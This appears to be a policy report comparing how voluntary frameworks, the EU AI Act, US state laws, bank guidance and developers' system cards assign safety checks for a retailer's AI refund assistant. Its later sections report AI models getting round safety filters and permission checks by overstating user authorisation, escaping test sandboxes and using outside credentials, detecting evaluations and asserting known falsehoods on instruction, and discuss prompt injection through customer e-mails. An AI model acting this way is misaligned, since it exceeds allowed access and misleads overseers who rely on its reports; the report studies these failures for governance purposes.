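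But a default owner must still be able to make the check. The retailer can attack its own chatbot to see what leaks, but it has to rely on what its suppliers show it about the model and the platform. CoSAI lists the evidence a buyer should ask for, such as model cards, reports of adversarial testing and SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that such evidence matters more than naming owners, because buyers and regulators can't act on an assignment that nobody can prove. CoSAI's list is a sensible start, but a small retailer can't make a large supplier provide anything on it.

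The one-party rule also weakens as systems act more independently. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organisation is accountable for the agent's actions. At levels 2 and 3, accountability moves to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps and guardrails. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability, while the organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries.

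The retailer's assistant operates at two levels. Large refunds wait for approval, which is level 2, and small ones go out automatically, which is closer to level 4. So which party is responsible for a wrong refund may depend on the amount.

CoSAI is clearest about stopping a system, where its guidance is more specific than anything in the statutes. Application developers must build a way for people to intervene, and organisations must decide who may use it and train those people. At levels 2 and 3, somebody should test it every quarter and record the result. At levels 4 and 5, somebody should test the "kill switch" monthly or after each deployment.

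### Who is who in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and also divides the work by role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the relevant articles and postponed others. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

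The Act uses different terms from those used so far. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, defines a "provider" as a party that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds an assistant for its own use on somebody else's model is therefore both the system's provider and its deployer, while one that buys a finished assistant is only a deployer.

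| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" (Article 55) | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Articles 13 to 15) | Write instructions for use, design for human oversight, ensure accuracy and security | December 2027, or August 2028 for products |
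| Company that changes a system (Article 25) | Take over the provider's duties in certain cases | As above |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor | As above |
| All providers and deployers of AI systems (Article 4) | Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |

"High-risk" is a legal category that covers the uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The 2027 and 2028 dates are the postponed ones. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

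### What the model's developer has to pass on

Article 53 requires a developer to keep two sets of documents (European Commission, *Article 53*). The first describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and the developer must give it to regulators on request. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into a system. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties, but the developer may protect its trade secrets.

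The retailer that builds its own assistant has a right to the second set of documents, but Article 53 doesn't expressly entitle it to the test results in the first. A careful developer could disclose in the second set that its 1% figure for prompt injection assumes a competent reviewer, because that is surely a limitation, but the article doesn't specifically require this. A company that only buys a finished assistant has no claim under the article. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both sets unless the model has systemic risk.

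A model counts as having systemic risk if it is among the most capable, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended articles, lists the extra duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce risks across the Union as a whole; secure the model against theft and tampering; and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties cover help with weapons or large cyberattacks, but they don't require the developer to check whether a stranger's e-mail can trigger a refund in one shop.

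Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition has explicitly made providers responsible for one kind of refusal. A provider may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A company that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertising does not break the rule, so the duty to check the safeguards stays with the provider.

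### High-risk systems and the companies that change them

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the circumstances that may lead to risk and the human oversight it needs. These instructions are the Act's nearest equivalent to a car supplier's list of assumptions. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person can effectively oversee it. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five abilities that the design must give the overseer, including the ability to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should overrule it), and override or stop the system. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and protection against attackers who try to manipulate the system.

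For a high-risk system, one party has a duty that covers most of the retailer's eight properties. But the refund assistant is not high-risk, because the annex doesn't list customer service. For that assistant, the Act requires documentation from the developer, support for staff AI literacy and disclosure to customers that they are dealing with a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the refunds are right.

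Suppose a different retailer buys a finished assistant from a software company, and its personnel department starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, as amended and reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The software company is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

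The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This is much of what the retailer would need to make the check. But the original provider has none of these obligations if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can do that with a sentence in its terms of use, and the retailer would then have the whole duty without this help.

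Another paragraph of Article 25 partly makes up for this. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs. The vendor's disclaimer applies only to the earlier paragraph, so the retailer could argue that the vendor still has to make such an agreement. Regulators can now fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching either paragraph. Free and open-source components are exempt from the agreement requirement, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. This is odd in practice, because a company that publishes a model for anonymous download may never learn which providers it needs an agreement with.

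The agreement matters most when the model changes. A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. If a model developer replaces the model inside a hiring system, the system's provider has to determine whether that is a substantial modification, which it can do only if it knows about the replacement. No one has a comparable duty to rerun the refund assistant's old cases after an update.

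### Deployers and their staff

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This comes close to the three conditions of ownership. The deployer must also use the system as instructed, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think normal use presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

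The article doesn't require the deployer to test the system on its own cases before using it. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may never look for a danger that the provider left out of them. The deployer also doesn't have to measure how many errors its overseers catch. A course certificate might serve as proof of their training even if the course didn't change what they notice.

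Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who may be harmed and what they will do about it. The assessment is a written analysis and doesn't require trials of the system.

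The duty to support staff AI literacy is the only one that reaches nearly every business. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The current version, quoted in *AI literacy* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, requires measures that "support the development" of literacy. The European Union explains in the amending regulation that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. That reasoning is fair for a corner shop that uses AI to write advertisements, but the amendment also removed the only duty that concerned how much the retailer's approval staff know. The retailer can now comply by offering a good course, even if no one learns from it how to recognise a wrong refund.

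### American laws for the largest developers

The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind, but three states have passed laws covering developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage severe risks. California defines a large developer as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York uses the same revenue figure. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying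 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The laws differ most in their reporting deadlines and in who checks developers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York developers will have 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU normally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, which it defines much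 more broadly than these states do, to include one person's death or serious harm to property.

These laws mainly cover one of the retailer's eight properties, the refusal of dangerous requests, and only where the danger is on a very large scale. If a customer learned to make toxic gas from cleaning products, the harm would fall below California's threshold unless dozens of people were hurt. The laws create no duties for a shop that builds on a model, but the shop benefits indirectly because developers in California must publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer could also state its assumptions of use in that document.

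The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls that auditors should check against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. In October the administration's AI task force also told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). These measures again cover developers and their suppliers, but not the businesses that build on their models.

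### Banks have to check what they buy

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. They had in mind models such as those that estimate the chance that a borrower will default. In the guidance, known as SR 11-7, they told banks to validate such models before relying on them and to keep validating them in use.

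A bank that bought a model from a vendor still had to validate its own use of it. It was first expected to ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, intended use, limitations, assumptions and test results. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank was expected to rely more on checks it could do from outside, such as varying the inputs, comparing results with other models and comparing predictions with actual outcomes. It was also expected to document any adjustments it made for its own business and prepare for the vendor to withdraw the model or stop supporting it.

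The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people independent enough to criticise the model, competent enough to find its faults and influential enough to get it changed. These requirements overlap with the conditions of ownership, and they make the organisation that uses the model responsible for meeting all of them internally. For the retailer, this would mean that a team separate from the one that built the assistant reruns last month's refunds, compares the results with what investigators later found, and can block the launch.

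A shop may not be able to afford this approach. Large banks employ departments of validators, and bank supervisors examine their work. SR 11-7 also defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which fits a loan-default score better than an AI-written e-mail. CoSAI still cited it in May 2026, but observed that it applies differently to AI and that unclear accountability makes it impossible to assign ownership of model risk when several vendors are involved. Supervisors can revise or replace such guidance, so the 2011 text is better evidence that a duty to validate purchased models is workable than of what a bank must do about a chatbot today.

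### Who should pay when something goes wrong

Rules about who checks an AI system often don't specify who pays for the damage it causes. Developers' contracts often shift part of that cost to customers. If neither a statute nor a contract settles who pays, courts have to decide between the developer and the deployer.

Much of the argument over who should pay when a model causes harm is about control. A developer decides how to train a model, when to release it and whether to withdraw it, and the businesses that use it cannot retrain it. People who want developers to pay point out that a weakness in one model can hurt the customers of thousands of businesses. The other side replies that a retailer, for example, chose to connect the model to a refund tool and a customer database, wrote its instructions and set the amount above which a person must approve a refund.

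What each party knows is also an argument for making it pay. Developers know about weaknesses they found in testing and may not have published. Retailers know their refund policy, their fraud problem and how tired their staff are. Making developers pay gives them a reason to investigate how customers use the model, and making retailers pay gives them a reason to ask harder questions before buying.

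The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For an AI system, who that is can depend on how many businesses use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each retailer using a model loses $3,000 a year to refunds triggered by prompt injection. Each retailer could prevent the loss with a strict limit in its refund tool, at $2,000 a year, or the developer could prevent it for all of them by training the model better, at $10 million a year. With 10,000 retailers, the limits would cost $20 million in total, so the developer could prevent the losses more cheaply, but with 1,000 retailers they would cost only $2 million, so the retailers could. The two measures cost the same at 5,000 retailers. In reality, neither would stop every attack, and the cheapest solution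 may need some effort from both the developer and the retailers.

The main argument for shared liability is that it gives retailers a reason to limit their refund tools and developers a reason to fix weaknesses that only show up in other companies' products. Each would have less reason to do so if the other paid for everything. But courts then have to divide responsibility for a failure that both contributed to, which is slow and expensive, and an injured customer may have to sue several companies. The law can let the customer recover the full amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves, but the richest company may then end up paying for the others' mistakes.

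In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive could have applied to both providers and deployers, but an injured person would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

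EU member states have to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It can also make the maker of a defective component liable, as well as a company that substantially modifies a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A customer wrongly denied a refund by an AI assistant would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

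In the autumn of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Some legal experts doubt that existing law is enough, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable.

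Several proposals in Congress would place more of the burden on developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a careful developer would have a defence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of these had become law by early December.

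Supporters of liability without fault can argue that victims can't inspect a developer's work, and that a developer who has to pay for all the harm will think harder about whether to release a model. Opponents can reply that such liability would make developers insure against their customers' choices, which could discourage them from publishing open models. Under any of these proposals, a company could decide that paying for occasional harm is cheaper than testing for it. Liability gives somebody a reason to check the refund assistant, but it doesn't ensure that they have the access to do so.

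### The eight properties against the rules

In the table below, a dash means an instrument contains no specific duty for that property, though a general duty to manage risk might cover it. The column for high-risk systems does not apply to the retailer's refund assistant, but shows what the law would require if the assistant were high-risk. The White House accord has no column because its minimum standards are not due until January 2027.

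| Property | CoSAI (voluntary) | EU AI Act, duties in force | EU AI Act, high-risk systems from 2027 | US state laws | Bank guidance of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Model developer | Developers of the most capable models; providers, for prohibited intimate images | — | Large developers, for catastrophic risks | — |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Split among four parties | Developers of the most capable models, for systemic risks only | System provider | — | — |
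| Factual accuracy in the domain | — | — | System provider; deployer for input data it controls | — | Bank validates its own use |
| Limits on what the system may do | Application developer builds them; organisation sets them | — | — | — | Bank may restrict a model's use |
| Stable behaviour after an update | Model developer discloses versions | Model developer updates its documents | System provider, if the change is substantial | — | Bank revalidates after material changes |
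| Acceptable behaviour over long conversations | — | — | — | — | — |
| Staff able to notice errors | "End User/Organization", through training | Providers and deployers support literacy | Provider designs for oversight; deployer assigns competent people | — | — |
| Ability to stop or roll back | Application developer builds the override; organisation sets the policy | — | Provider builds a way to stop; deployer suspends use | — | Bank plans for losing the vendor's model |

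## What frontier developers test and what they leave to customers

Developers test their models in conversations of several turns, although no law in force requires anyone to check whether, for example, a refund assistant still follows its rules late in a long conversation. They also test much else that no statute mentions. They report the results in system cards, some more than 200 pages long, and explain in usage policies and technical guides what is left for customers to do.

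A system card describes the version and configuration of a model that its developer tested. Anthropic released Claude 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after version 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which answers more questions about biology and cybersecurity.

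### The same model in two settings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives two sets of results for many tests. Anthropic first ran these tests through the API, the interface customers' software uses to reach the model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). It then ran them on claude.ai, its chat service, with the system prompt that public users get.

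| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Harmless responses to single risky requests about disordered eating | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests about elections | 99.7% | 100% |
| Appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations about elections | 90% | 88% |

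In the self-harm test, the share of poor responses fell from 40% to 6%. Anthropic had found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, so before launch it added wording to the claude.ai prompt to discourage this. The retailer buys the model in the first column, without that wording, and writes its own instructions about parcels and warranties. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to add comparable safeguards where "users may be in distress", but a retailer may not realize this applies to its customers until one of them writes in distress.

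A system prompt does not always help. In the multi-turn election test, the results with and without one differ by less than their margins of error of five and six percentage points.

Anthropic also tested refusals when the model acts as an agent. In Claude Code, its programming tool, it gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time and helped with 98.4% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. When the model controlled a computer in a sealed-off test environment, it refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters it uses in its products, so users of those products would probably see fewer failures. A customer who builds an agent needs to know which of those filters come with the API.

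OpenAI and Google report some safety results as comparisons between models. In its summary of the tests on GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from adversarial testers. OpenAI also found that Astra responds more safely when it is acting as an agent and is asked to help with fraud or violent attacks. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These comparisons can help a retailer choose between two models, but they don't show how often the chosen model will fail.

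### Injected instructions and claims of authority

Both companies test resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic reports results for programming, computer use and web browsing. It also found version 5.1 to be its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection next to its jailbreak tests, which cover attempts by users themselves to get a model to break its rules.

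Anthropic's injection results describe a filter and two models working together. In Anthropic's products, an automatic filter can block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic left this fallback on for the tests, which is reasonable because its users will encounter it too. But the results may not carry over if the retailer's set-up handles blocked requests differently. In any case, Anthropic has not tested the retailer's mailbox with the retailer's refund tool attached.

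Some fraudsters will simply claim that a manager has already approved the refund, without using hidden instructions. Anthropic found that version 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. However, it is less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also caught the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

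That is a low rate, but programmers at an AI company aren't trying to get refunds they aren't owed. The retailer would do better to put the refund limit in the refund tool, where persuading the model can't change it, and test that the tool enforces it. The developer's result matters more for decisions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether to believe a customer who reports a missing parcel.

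The newest results on staying within limits are better. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that version 5.2 is less likely than its predecessors to break out of a sandbox in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI tests whether GPT-6 Astra respects warnings and an automatic review of its actions. The company has also replayed its own programmers' traffic to forecast misbehaviour, which is closer to real work than an invented task but covers only work done at OpenAI.

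### Accuracy, long conversations and updates

Developers measure accuracy on general knowledge and on professional tasks in fields such as medicine and law. When Anthropic asked version 5.1 factual questions to answer from memory, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. For the retailer, this result matters more as a sign that the model may guess when unsure than as a measure of what it knows. Only the retailer has the current returns policy, so only the retailer can find out whether the assistant guesses when the policy doesn't cover a case.

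The multi-turn tests mostly involve users who push towards something harmful. In Anthropic's election tests, one simulated user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model refused every time, but while refusing, it described how such a list could be put together. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this. An assistant can undermine a refund rule in the same way, by declining to pay and then explaining which claim would have been accepted. OpenAI also runs multi-turn jailbreak tests and tests in which simulated users talk about their mental health. These are useful tests of character under pressure, but they have little to do with whether an assistant remembers that sale items can't be returned when it reaches the fiftieth turn.

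When a model is updated, a card gives the retailer average scores for the old and new models. Some scores can rise while others fall. Version 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 on political even-handedness, at 98.3% against 94.9%, but its refusal rate for harmful computer tasks was eight points below that of Opus 5. Anthropic also notes that scores for older models differ from those in their original cards because it has since updated its evaluations. The retailer has to rerun last month's refunds itself to find out whether the new model would decide them the same way. It has some time to do this because Anthropic promises, in its developer documentation, at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

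Six days after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested.

### Two properties that the tests leave out

Anthropic's card for version 5.1 has no section on whether people notice the model's mistakes. Its studies with human participants instead measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise with the newest model, in which 13 of 16 participants working on a task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment",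 such as citing research that was only superficially relevant.

A study like this has most of what is needed to test whether people notice errors: skilled users, a realistic task and a known type of mistake. Anthropic could also count how many of the bad citations the participants caught. The count would be weak evidence about the retailer's staff, who look at refunds on a different screen and under time pressure, but it would give customers a first idea of how hard the model's mistakes are to see.

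Developers also don't test whether the retailer can stop the system. They study whether a model would interfere with the people who control it, but the retailer wants to know whether a named employee can halt all refunds within five minutes. Even with a perfectly obedient model, the halt would fail if nobody on the night shift had the password, and only a drill at the retailer would reveal that problem.

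### What customers agree to do

Developers assign some checks to customers through their usage policies. Anthropic's September 2025 policy sets extra requirements for consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance and employment. The business must have "a qualified professional in that field" review advice or decisions before they reach the people affected, and it must tell people that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". Google's policy similarly forbids automated decisions "without human supervision" when they damage people's rights.

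Refunds for shoes and kettles are probably not on any of these lists. The retailer must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, because Anthropic requires this of all consumer-facing chatbots. But the retailer chose on its own to set a refund threshold, create an approval queue and train its staff.

Even where a policy requires review, it sets no standard for how well the review works. A hospital complies whether its clinician catches 5% or 90% of the model's errors. The developer can suspend an account that breaks the rules, but it can't see the clinician's screen, and how much of the traffic it can see depends on its data-retention terms. Customers also differ in bargaining power. A shop accepts the policy as written, while a very large customer may refuse a developer's limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

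The technical guides go further, but following them is optional. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs "wherever possible". For agents, it tells customers to leave approval prompts on for tools and to keep untrusted text out of the instructions that carry the customer's authority. Anthropic advises customers to define success for their application and build evaluations that resemble their real tasks. A retailer that followed all this advice would cover a good part of its list, but nobody checks whether it has done so.

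### Whose instructions the model follows

Developers also train their models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. Anthropic sets out the order of priority in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec. The two companies use different terms. In the Model Spec, a "developer" is a company that builds on OpenAI's model, which this report calls a deployer.

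| Source of the instruction | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Anthropic | "Root" and "system" levels |
| The retailer's standing instructions | "Operator" | "Developer" level |
| Someone chatting with the assistant | "User" | "User" level |
| Text in attachments, web pages and database results | Information to consider | No authority by default |

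OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, in which a higher level overrides a lower one. Defaults rank below the user's instructions, and either the deploying company or the user can change them. Anthropic describes its own ranking as rough. Anthropic says Claude should treat an operator like "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer" and follow odd instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them.

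A deployer can restrict much of what the assistant does. The retailer can also rename it, confine it to orders and returns, and tell it not to discuss certain topics. Deployers can turn on some behaviors too, such as believing what users say about their occupations. A pharmacy supplier might need this, but a shoe shop would have little reason to use it. A deployer can't, however, give its customers more authority than it has itself.

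Other behaviour stays fixed. Claude is not supposed to help with weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever its instructions. The constitution also includes protections for users against operators. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency services if a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These protections let the developer limit what deployers can do even where no regulator is watching, provided the model follows the constitution.

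Anthropic found that version 5.1 more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. If a retailer instructs the assistant to describe every item as nearly sold out, the assistant might therefore comply. Customers wouldn't see the instruction, and the retailer is unlikely to report it.

The ranking also makes the retailer's software design a safety decision. If the software passes each customer's e-mail to the model as a user message, the model should try to do what the e-mail asks, within the retailer's rules. If the software passes on the same e-mail as a document, the model should take note of any instructions in it without obeying them. The second design is safer against injection, but a programmer at the retailer then has to write the instructions that the model acts on. A developer can train the model to respect this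 distinction, but it can't tell in the laboratory which design its own customers will use.

### How much other companies disclose

Few companies publish as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information on each of 30 agents, using public material and correspondence with the companies. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Some of those companies may have run tests privately, but buyers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

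The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores foundation model developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in the December 2025 edition that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition has new indicators and covers some companies for the first time. The areas where companies disclosed least included what happens after release, such as how people use their models and with what effects, which is also the information deployers would most like to compare with their own experience.

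A high score on either index doesn't mean a product is safe, because a company could test a model badly and still score well by publishing everything about it.

### Safety claims after someone changes the model

The large developers' model cards cover models that they run themselves. An open-weight model keeps its card even after someone has retrained it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines how adequate cards remain after retraining, using the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, as of 11 January 2026.

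Nearly all of the models, 498, had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for what people may do with the model. The researchers also searched the documents for words connected with safety. How full the documentation was depended on which company had published it, not on how popular the model was. Counting words is a crude measure, since a card that says a model "may generate harmful content" counts as a match even though it gives no useful detail. The paper also criticizes many of the cards for including such warnings without saying how anyone tested the model, how it failed or under what kind of attack.

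The cards also leave out where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of good and bad answers. The model may then inherit its refusal habits from a system its user has never heard of. A retailer that downloads such a model and trains it on company e-mails can't tell which of those habits the training is likely to disturb.

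The proposed replacement has three parts. A "safety card" would record a model's ancestry, how its makers trained it to behave safely, and the tests they ran, in enough detail to repeat them. A standard use policy would replace each company's own rules. A new type of licence would make the policy binding on people who modify the model and pass it on. This licence addresses a conflict between use policies and the permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, that 61% of the 500 models have. Those licences let people use a model for anything, so they leave little room for a use policy.

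The safety card is the most useful part, because a retailer could use it to decide which tests to rerun after its own training. The licence is less dependable because, according to the paper, it is doubtful that copyright protects model weights. A licence based on copyright might therefore be unenforceable, though a contract that the downloader actively accepts might avoid this problem. Developers of open models also have few practical ways to find out who has broken the terms.

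### Developers as judges of their own tests

The company that sells a model runs most of the tests that customers can read about. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that developers decide which risks count, set the thresholds for dangerous capability and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Meta, for instance, commits to going ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself defines.

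Singhal distinguishes safety from security. He uses an international standard's definition of safety, under which a system is safe when society tolerates its remaining risk, taking into account who uses it and how they can be expected to misuse it. A system is secure when it stays within boundaries set by an owner. He argues that developers' safety frameworks provide security, mostly around the model alone, and that a company could comply fully with its framework while the deployed system remained unsafe. This is true for the retailer, whose model can be well below every threshold for weapons and cyberattacks and still give away money.

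Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to two of them, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps with new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't do so because a model was about to reach it.

Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, makes a similar complaint about Claude 5.2. He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable than the last one, and then decides whether this crosses a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he disputes the one on autonomy. He cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which estimates that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

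Developers are sometimes strict when they assess their own models. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement and rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

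The main reply to Singhal is that someone has to test versions of the model without safeguards, examine its internal workings and watch how it behaves in the developer's own offices, and before release only the developer can arrange that. But the developer doesn't have to do all the work itself. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access to versions of its models with and without refusal training. METR tested version 5.1, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, both tested GPT-6 Astra.

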